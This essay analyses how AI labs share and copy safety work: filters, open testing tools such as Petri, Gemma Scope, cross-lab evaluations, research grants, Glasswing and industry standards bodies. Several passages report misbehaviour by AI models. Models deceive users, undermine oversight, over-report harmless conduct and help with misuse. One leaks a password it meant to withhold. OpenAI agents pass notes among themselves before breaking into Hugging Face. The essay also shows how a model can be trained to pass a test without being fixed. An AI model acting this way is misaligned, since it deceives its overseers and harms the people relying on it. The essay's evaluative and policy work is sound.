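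Zarkesh thinks this attitude has weakened Anthropic's influence. Once a lab has alienated the people it wants to influence, he wrote, "it is difficult to lead them by example", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). He also criticised Amodei for dismissing an important OpenAI safety disclosure in one sentence, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). In the letter, Zarkesh praises OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its base models predict text. Labs guard such figures closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He would like Amodei and Sam Altman to talk to each other more.

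He has a good point about agreements to slow down, which are the main subject of his letter. A lab that slows down loses ground if its rivals secretly carry on, and even with outside inspectors, each lab will have to trust the others in ambiguous cases. But a developer can copy a filter from a company it dislikes, because the filter will work whatever that company does next. Amodei and other founders of Anthropic left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, yet OpenAI published its own framework three months after Anthropic did.

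Distrust could still slow copying. Adapting a safety measure to a different model often takes advice from the people who built the measure, who will help colleagues more freely than enemies. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has restricted the use of Claude Fable 5 for developing frontier AI because it fears helping others build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. That may be prudent, but it is unlikely to make developers who encounter the restriction more receptive to Anthropic's advice on safety.

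Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting important precedents in safety and transparency. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that the company has "probably" improved some of its competitors' safety practices. So the critics object mainly to the harm Anthropic has done in gaining influence, not to a lack of influence. Zarkesh believes that by pushing the frontier forward, the company has pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. He also thinks it has sped up Chinese developers, who can train their models on the output of Anthropic's. Karnofsky would answer that most of these companies would be racing anyway. If he is wrong, a few copied safety measures would do little to make up for the racing Anthropic has caused.

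### When only some developers adopt a measure

Partial adoption can achieve much less in AI than it does with eggs. If half the food companies keep their promise, their hens are better off whatever the other companies do. But someone who wants instructions for making a biological weapon can go to another AI developer if only half of them block such requests. A single capable developer that drops the filter for a few months could undo much of the good the rest have done.

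This applies most strongly to misuse, because the person doing harm can choose which model to use. It applies less to accidents. If four of five labs monitor their AI agents properly, the fifth may still lose control of one, but such an accident is less likely overall. Karnofsky acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that measures used by Anthropic alone would not protect the world from a reckless competitor, and said this is why he wants other developers to adopt them. If most of the leading developers take precautions, he expects their AI systems to be able to detect and stop most of the dangerous ones, though he said biological weapons might be an exception.

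Safety research that seems to help everyone might even make things worse if only some labs adopt it. Labs don't have to use a new safety measure unless the law requires it, so careful labs might adopt it and slow down while reckless labs ignore it. The reckless labs' models would then improve faster, which would attract investors and give those labs better AI to use in their own research, so their lead would grow.

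The strength of this objection depends on the safety tax. Suppose two labs are level, and a safety measure slows the careful one by the same percentage that it adds to the lab's compute use. At 23.7 percent, the figure for the early Constitutional Classifiers, the careful lab would need almost 30 months to do what its rival does in 24. At 1 percent, it would finish about a week late. The real delay would be smaller, because the filters run on customers' conversations and take nothing directly from research. Reducing the compute a measure needs therefore answers most of this objection, and also makes adoption more likely.

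Some safety measures, however, will always set a lab back. Anthropic had the first of its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Constantin reports that Amodei wrote that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, according to Anthropic, China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Its developer, Z.ai, is one of the companies without a published framework. This is the kind of case we would expect if the argument is right, although Z.ai might have caught up just as fast, or even faster, if Anthropic had released Mythos in February.

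Company rankings do not fit the prediction so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind get the best safety grades in the Future of Life Institute's index and also make the strongest public models. This may only mean that rich companies can afford both, and the pattern could change if AI systems take over more of the research and small leads start growing quickly. People who make the uneven-adoption argument usually conclude that safety advocates should put more money and effort into policy. That conclusion is compatible with developing cheap measures, since a government can far more easily require a measure that adds 1 percent to costs than one that adds 24 percent.

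### What evidence would settle it

Little public information exists about when and why developers adopt safety measures, so it is hard to tell whether they copy their rivals. For each measure, a useful record would show when each developer began working on it and when it came into use, whose work the developer drew on, and whether a law or a customer's contract required the measure by then. Publication dates are a rough substitute, because a company may use a safeguard for a year before describing it. Internal design documents would be much better. They could show, for instance, whether the engineers who built OpenAI's two-stage monitor had Anthropic's filters in mind or had already been working on the problem.

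The fall in the cost of Constitutional Classifiers is a natural test of whether cost was holding other developers back. If it was, more of them should have begun using such filters after January 2026, including some that no law obliges to. If only developers that already had good filters adopted the cheaper design, cost was probably not the main obstacle. It would also help to know whether adopters keep their filters on when biologists complain and a competitor offers those biologists a more permissive model.

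For safety frameworks, the best comparison is between companies that the new laws cover and companies that they don't. If DeepSeek or Z.ai published a serious framework without facing a legal deadline, that would be better evidence that companies follow each other's example than another update from a company that California can fine. The Future of Life Institute could collect some of this information by asking in its survey where each safeguard came from, although not every company responds.

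## The case for giving away tools, tests, research money and model access

The third view is that a lab should assign its next available researchers to help people outside it, rather than work mostly on its own products and hope rivals copy its safeguards. Customers, investors and the fear of embarrassment already push a lab to fix its own models, so ten more people on that work may change little. University researchers, small developers and the volunteers who maintain widely used software don't have the same backing, and most also lack money, early access to frontier models and the computing power to study them closely.

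### Whether own-model work would happen anyway

One version of this argument, aimed at people who fund AI safety, assumes that a company spends on safety until another dollar would no longer pay for itself in customers kept or scandals avoided. If a charity does some of the same work for free, the company can cut its own spending and end up about as safe as before. The charity therefore gains little by funding work that a lab would have produced within a few months, and should look for work that no company has a commercial reason to do.

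The argument needs adjusting for a lab's own leaders, because they would have to fill the gap. Suppose they move ten researchers from fixing faults that customers complain about to building shared tools. The complaints continue, so the lab soon replaces eight of them. The field gains ten researchers' work, and the lab's own models lose only two researchers' work. If the ten had instead been working on containing models inside the lab, which no customer asks for, the lab might replace only two, and its models would lose eight researchers' work. These figures are invented, but the argument is much weaker for containment than for faults that customers notice. It also assumes that the lab can find replacements, which is doubtful if only a few hundred people can do the job.

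The replacements may also do worse work. A team under commercial pressure can train a model until it passes the test that embarrassed the company, without fixing the cause of the failure. Commercial pressure can come too late, so some of the work that "would have happened anyway" happens only after an accident. OpenAI's agents passed notes to one another for months before they broke into Hugging Face, and the company moved resources towards safety only after the break-in.

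The same reasoning applies to the recipients of gifts. A rich rival that is given a free test suite may write fewer tests of its own. A doctoral student or an unpaid programmer has no safety budget to cut, so gifts to people like these should add more to the total amount of safety work.

Some people go further and argue that preventing a small accident might delay the rules that would prevent a large one, because visible accidents push governments to act. That is a poor reason for a lab to leave its own models less safe, since the lab can't know which accidents will stay small and owes something to the victims. The argument better supports favouring shared tests, which can reveal a fault to governments and the public before it hurts anyone.

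### Open tools: Petri

Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, came out of the company's programme for research fellows. To test whether a model would report its employer's wrongdoing, for example, a user describes the situation in a few sentences. Petri's auditor model then invents a company, gives the model under test a job there, and plants incriminating documents for it to find. Anthropic says that testing an idea this way takes a person only minutes.

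For the launch, Anthropic ran 111 sets of starting instructions on 14 frontier models. The models sometimes deceived users, undermined oversight or helped with misuse. Some also tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as a company releasing clean water into the sea. These models may have been responding to the scenario's resemblance to a whistleblower story rather than weighing the harm. A researcher who wrote only a few tests by hand could easily have missed this behavior.

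The UK's AI Security Institute used a version of Petri before its public release. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* added 70 scenarios, along with measures to stop models noticing that they were being tested. The third version connects to Bloom, another open tool, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains Petri, also offers the testing tools Inspect and Scout.

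Anthropic's announcement of the handover names the institute as an outside user of Petri but mentions no rival developers using it. Petri can still be useful without their adoption because it only needs to exchange messages with a model. A government or university can therefore test a model even if its developer has no interest in the results, though the developer may then leave any faults unfixed.

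### Research material: Gemma Scope

Petri studies what a model does. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in July 2024, helps researchers study what happens inside one. At any point in its working, a language model's internal activity is a list of thousands of numbers, and each number plays a part in many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites this list, x, as a much longer list, f, in which almost every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list from f. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

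‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖f‖₀

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, ‖f‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in f, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. Researchers hope each remaining entry, or "feature", will stand for something a person can recognise, such as dates or flattery.

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 of these networks, with over 30 million features in total, for two models in Google's open-weight Gemma 2 family. Making them took about 15 percent of the computing used to train the larger model, which has nine billion parameters. Google DeepMind also had to store about 20 million gigabytes of the models' internal activity. Few universities could do this, but a student can download a finished network and start work the same day.

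The results for safety have been mixed. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a much simpler method did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. One benefit of making the material public was that outsiders could check that conclusion. Google DeepMind still released a second, larger Gemma Scope in December 2025, for the Gemma 3 models, but it is hard to point to a model that became safer because of either release.

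### Shared tests: OpenAI and Anthropic examine each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It reached them through the public API, the connection that ordinary software customers use. Both companies also relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the filters wouldn't interrupt the tests. The results that OpenAI (2025) published fall into four groups:

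| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | As well as OpenAI's best models, or slightly better |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini |
| Not making up facts | Refused as many as 70% of the questions, and were often wrong when they did answer |
| Not scheming against the people in charge | Sonnet 4 did about as well as o3, the best of OpenAI's models; Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering |

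The third result is that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers, in a test that didn't let them look anything up. Which models did better depends on what a user wants. In one transcript, Opus 4 recognised an attempt to extract a password, wrote in its reasoning that it would return an empty answer, and then gave the password away.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than Claude and o3 to go along with malicious requests, including ones about terrorist attacks and biological weapons, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

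OpenAI's response offers little evidence that the exercise made its models safer. The company wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. It pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it had launched that model in early August, weeks before the two companies published their findings. Some of Anthropic's scenarios were new to OpenAI, which found them useful as a further check, but the exercise seems to have mostly confirmed what OpenAI knew. Outsiders gained more, because they could read each company's results on its rival's models.

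The two companies have not repeated it. In 2026 they and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement, The Information reported in September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had API access to the other's released models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data. The companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relied on a second-hand account. Ehsan guesses, plausibly, that lawyers may dislike a written warning from a rival because it would be evidence against a company that released the model anyway.

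The deal also would not have covered the most worrying models of 2026. Under its terms, Anthropic could not have tested the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because that model was never meant for release. In September, however, OpenAI said it was working on safety problems with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

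### Research money: the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, the international fund for independent research to which OpenAI gave $7.5 million, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million and about 16 backers, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several governments. Researchers can also get computing power, free use of models, and advice from the institute's alignment team.

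The institute oversees project selection. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI says its contribution, about a fifth of the total, increases the number of projects the fund can support but does not affect which ones are chosen. Partner organisations add money for researchers in their own countries. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that will receive up to $165,000 a year.

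It is too early to judge what the grants have achieved. The projects won their funding in February, and the institute's overview gives the sums and the number of projects but no findings. Particle.news reported plans for a second round in the summer of 2026. However, the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A research group that hires people for a new field needs to know whether there will be money after the first grant.

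Giving money appeals to a lab because it takes up few of the lab's own researchers. At the invented price used earlier, $100,000 for a month of a researcher's time, OpenAI's gift would pay for 75 months of work. The imaginary lab's ten researchers can do only 60 months of work between them in the six months before the release, and they could stay on the lab's own model. But money isn't enough for work that needs things outside researchers can't buy, such as records of how a frontier model behaved during training.

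### Help for small developers and defenders

Some gifts go to people who don't do safety research. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers that developers can use to filter what their products accept or produce. A developer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model checks each message against the policy and gives its decision with the reasoning behind it. A video game forum could ban discussion of cheating, then lift the ban the next day without retraining the model. The forum can also run the model on its own servers, so its users' messages needn't go to OpenAI.

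OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better on a difficult policy, and that reasoning about every message is slow and takes a lot of compute. It said that in some of its own launches, such safety reasoning had taken as much as 16 percent of total compute. A small developer may not be able to pay for that much compute even though the model itself is free, and would then have to use the model only on messages that a cheaper filter had already flagged.

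Project Glasswing is much larger. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding flaws in software, before models with similar abilities became widely available to attackers. It began with about 50 partners, including companies whose software runs much of the internet. Roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Anthropic also uses its models to look for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and reports what it finds to the maintainers.

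Partners with their own engineers got quick results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Open-source projects have been slower:

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
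| Share of checked findings that were real | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched after the report | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers are often volunteers, and by May several had told Anthropic that they were short of time. Some asked it to slow down. Businesses that used a related Anthropic product to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these businesses fixing their own software.

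VulnCheck, a critic, counts far fewer fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Its figure is 217, fewer than one for every 170 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this against Anthropic's data and found that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in a public ledger, but 629 flaws have been patched. Neither number includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that the 94.2 percent applies only to the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked, about a sixth of the total.

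Anthropic (2026) marks about 1,650 findings in the ledger as duplicates, meaning that each matches another of its own findings. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, also misreads these as flaws that other people found and fixed while Anthropic's reports sat waiting. VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That is weak evidence about whether the project is useful, since the aim is to repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

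VulnCheck's point about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, which a vast number of devices use to transfer data. In May he spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos had labeled as confirmed, and found only one vulnerability, of low severity. In November he had 45 more reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had gone through, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Curl may be a hard case, because many people have already searched its code. But even with a 94 percent success rate elsewhere, maintainers still lose time checking flaws that don't exist.

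### What makes a gift useful

Checking a report before sending it saves maintainers much of the work, but someone has to pay for the checking. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In response, it launched a free service that sends the model's reports without human review to maintainers who ask for them. Anthropic's guide to the service, *OSS Scanner*, says it is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes the projects that most need help.

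GitHub and Microsoft took the opposite approach in a pilot that cut thousands of raw findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Cornelißen runs a small service that similarly checks each flaw and gives the maintainer a proof they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. Cornelißen has an interest in the comparison, and a service that small can choose its cases. But the gap between 80 percent and 12 percent still suggests that a lab might do more good by moving some of its effort from finding flaws to checking and repairing them. Anthropic has said it intends to do this.

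The same applies to research tools, except that they need documentation and maintenance rather than a checked report. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model doesn't work on the next, so Google DeepMind had to build a new Gemma Scope for Gemma 3. Without maintenance, Petri's early scenarios would have become less informative as models learned to recognise tests. A lab that assigns ten researchers to build a tool should therefore expect to keep one or two of them on it afterwards, or to pay someone else to maintain it. Otherwise the tool may be of little use within a year.

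A shared test also has to work on other companies' models, which is difficult. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI tested Claude partly with messages that people at OpenAI had written while probing OpenAI's own models for weak points. The Claude models did well, but they may have different weak points that those messages didn't test. OpenAI also had to leave out some tests because the two companies structure their instructions to models differently. It concluded that common software and standards would make a repeat easier. An automated auditor such as Petri avoids part of this problem because it adapts to each response from the model being tested.

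The access also has to be deep enough for the question. Researchers with an API can find out whether a model deceives users, but they can't look inside it to learn why. Gemma Scope lets them look inside, though only at fairly small models. For years, outsiders had only shallow access to the strongest models. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro have narrowed the gap between those models and the ones outsiders can look inside, without an American lab giving anything away. But running and studying a model of that size takes a lot of computing power, so a lab that wants to help outside researchers may now do more by paying for their computing than by giving them free use of its own model.

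### Publicity and influence

Labs loudly publicize their gifts, and critics suspect that they give for the publicity. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He disputed that Mythos finds flaws better than other companies' models and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Mozilla's results don't settle whether Mythos is better than those models, because Mozilla compared it only with an older Claude.

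Anthropic has a partial answer to the second. Publishing a flaw before there is a patch would help attackers, so Anthropic first publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. This proves that Anthropic had written the description by the date it claims. It doesn't prove that the flaw was real or serious, and for that outsiders have to wait for the maintainers' verdicts. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical and maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way.

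A patch that closes a hole in a browser makes its users safer even if the lab provided it for publicity. Publicity becomes a problem when it decides what a lab gives, because finding 38,000 flaws makes a better headline than helping a volunteer repair 50. The same incentive favours launching new tools over maintaining old ones, though Petri's two major updates and its move to a nonprofit are evidence that Anthropic hasn't neglected that tool.

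Influence over research is harder to see, because a donor can shape a field without rejecting any proposals. Researchers tend to study whatever they have free tools and models for. Gemma Scope made sparse autoencoders far easier to work on than methods that nobody had spent millions of dollars preparing, and some students were presumably still choosing the subject after Google DeepMind's own team had become less enthusiastic about it. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. A lab can also offer access to the models it is proudest of, and a researcher who hopes to renew that access has a reason to write gently about them. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports similar doubts about the independence of the outside evaluators with whom Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work.

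The Alignment Project is reasonably protected against this because a government institute oversees the choice of projects and no single company supplies most of the money. This kind of protection works less well for model access, which a lab can withdraw by itself. To remove the suspicion, a lab could promise access for a fixed period, let someone else choose the recipients, and give up any right to approve what they publish.

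### What usage data would show

Labs usually report how much they gave away or how many people took it, but neither figure measures whether a model became safer. For example, a thousand downloads of gpt-oss-safeguard could come from programmers who used it to make their products safer or from programmers who tried it once out of curiosity.

Better evidence for Petri would be a case in which a developer ran it on a model before release, found a fault that the developer's own tests had missed, changed the model because of that fault, and tested it again with scenarios not used in training. The last step would show whether the repair works outside Petri's conversations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model deceives users in 8 percent of Petri's conversations before the repair and 2 percent afterwards. If it still deceives them in 7 percent of conversations that somebody else designed,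 the developer has mostly taught the model to pass Petri.

Hardly any such records are public. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 outside reports on frontier models and identified 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 percent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. Companies may well have fixed some of these faults without saying so, but outsiders can't tell how often a free test leads to a repair. A developer could change that by adding a few lines to the document it issues with each new model, saying which outside tools it used, what problems turned up and what it changed in response.

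Anthropic could use Glasswing to run a stronger test. It counts a flaw as patched if a patch arrives after its report, but some maintainers would have found and fixed the flaw without help. In May Anthropic had confirmed 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported. It could measure what share of these were patched anyway within, say, 90 days, and compare that with the share for flaws it had reported. If maintainers patched 5 percent of the unreported flaws and 15 percent of the reported ones, the reports would account for about ten of those 15 percentage points. Anthropic would have to compare flaws of similar severity in similar projects, since it presumably reports the most dangerous ones first.

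## The case for having joint or public bodies do the shared work

The fourth view is that a government, or a body that many developers own, should do the shared work. A lab that gives away tools or money decides for itself what to give, how much, and when to stop, and on this view no single company should make those decisions for everyone. A lab would support the shared work with money, information and staff on loan, and keep most of its ten researchers on its own models.

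One reason is that labs acting separately do too little work that others can use. The other is that a lab has a conflict of interest when it writes the tests or pays the critics.

### A lab's stake in its own tests

A lab can bias a test in its own favor without cheating. Suppose its researchers think of ten reasonable ways to measure how often a model deceives users. They try all ten on the lab's own model and get results from 2 to 8 percent, because each test covers different situations. The lab would rather publish the test that gives 2 percent, and outsiders will never see the other nine. If the whole field adopts that test, customers will compare every company's models in situations where this lab's model happens to do well.

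A lab's test sometimes favours its rivals at first, because labs often build tests around faults they have found in their own models, and other companies' models may not have those faults. But the lab then trains the faults away, and within a few months its model may score best on a test that is no longer much use.

Having labs pay their own auditors causes a similar problem. In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The promise is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each auditor will also want to keep its client. Credit rating agencies work on much the same terms, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave their top rating to thousands of mortgage securities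 that soon failed. A body that assigned auditors to labs and paid them from a common fund would remove the pressure to please a client.

Any body that does the shared work would have interests of its own, though, and these might bias its results. Labs that jointly own a testing body will prefer tests they can all pass. A government may be lenient with companies it wants to see win. An insurer has a financial reason to prevent the harms it pays for, but much less reason to worry about others.

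| | Who pays | Who decides | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Member companies | The members, or a board they appoint | Any company, by staying out or leaving |
| Public body | Taxpayers | Officials and ministers | A lab can refuse access to its models unless a law requires it |
| Compulsory pool | Every developer the law covers | A regulator, or the managers of a joint insurer | Only developers beyond the law's reach |

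### What members of the Frontier Model Forum tell each other

The labs already have a joint body. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about dangers peculiar to the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what they may report:

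- flaws in a model, such as a jailbreak, or a weakness that lets someone corrupt the data it learns from
- threats, meaning attempts to steal or manipulate a model, with any clues about who is behind them
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting without human control

Members can use this channel to warn only other members, and reporting is voluntary. The Forum had already tried the idea on a small scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had found, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies.

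Little is known about how much the members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says they have shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" requests, which could come from an honest biologist or from somebody making a weapon. But the update doesn't say how many reports members have shared or give an example of a company changing a model because of one. A commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The commenter also thinks a lab's lawyers might let it share sensitive research with other labs when they wouldn't let it publish.

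Free-riding is probably a smaller problem for warnings than for research. A lab that has found a jailbreak may need only an afternoon to describe it, and the other members may notice if a company never contributes. The limited membership is a bigger problem. If OpenAI finds a jailbreak that works on every large model, the agreement lets it warn Amazon but not xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek. The Forum says it intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

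The Forum has spent little on research. Its director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June that it had allocated more than $10 million to research and testing since its founding (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If that figure is close to the total and the six members paid all of it, each gave little more than half a million dollars a year. The economic argument predicts this kind of shortfall when any member can decline to pay more.

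Meserole asked Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones, because building on trusted relationships is faster. He has a stake in this advice because he runs one of those channels, the Forum. The Forum took 20 months from its founding to get the agreement signed, but a new body would probably need at least as long to win the same trust.

### A standards body without a supervisor

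Three of the Forum's members want something stronger. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He wanted most of its money to come from industry, so it could afford top researchers and enough computing power. In September OpenAI confirmed it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

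Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, explain how labs should keep their existing safety promises, and certify auditors, according to a Chinese summary by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The planners had not decided who would be members or whether the authority would run tests itself. The US Commerce Department already has a centre that tests models, but some of the planners thought it had too few resources.

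The labs first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, 李 reports. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first.

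The labs' planned body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms fund and which polices them. But FINRA's power comes from the government. US law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to it, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop trading. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. As Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the labs have not said what enforcement powers their body would have. Unless a law requires membership, a lab that failed a test could leave.

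In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, Graham Steele (2026) draws on banking to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, similarly argues that somebody has to make labs decide in the public interest. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes set up a new institution mainly to respond to public worry.

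The critics are right about enforcement, but government oversight isn't necessarily independent. Officials at the Commerce Department's centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and audits in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, partly because he doesn't want a regulator that the White House controls. FINRA avoids some of this problem because its staff work for neither the government nor a single firm. The labs' plan would also have this advantage, but it would lack the legal force that makes FINRA effective.

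Smaller companies have a different complaint, which is that their largest competitors would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Google could easily afford a test that costs $5 million to pass, for example, but the same test could put a startup out of business, even if nobody intended that. 李 reports that makers of open-weight models also fear being left out of the drafting, although the planners expected to leave most of those models, and Meta's, out of the first round of testing.

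Some companies have organised separately through the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by Nvidia. It had more than 120 members by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The alliance plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange to share information about threats involving AI agents, as Muncaster (2026) describes in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Two exchanges with different members are better than one closed exchange, but only if they pass urgent warnings to each other.

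### How airlines learned to share near misses

Claims Journal reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, defended the labs' cooperation by pointing to airlines' long history of helping each other on safety. Airlines do have that history, but the government helped them.

In December 1974 a TWA jet flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

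The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. The FAA pays for the scheme, while NASA removes names and publishes the lessons for everyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The scheme has since received more than two million reports.

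AI has nothing comparable. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, uses the Hugging Face break-in to show the gaps. California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Kara recommends that mandatory reports cover near misses and anything that happens in training, testing or internal use. He also wants governments to test protections for companies that report early and candidly, like those the FAA gives pilots.

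On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web, November 2026). The signers promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

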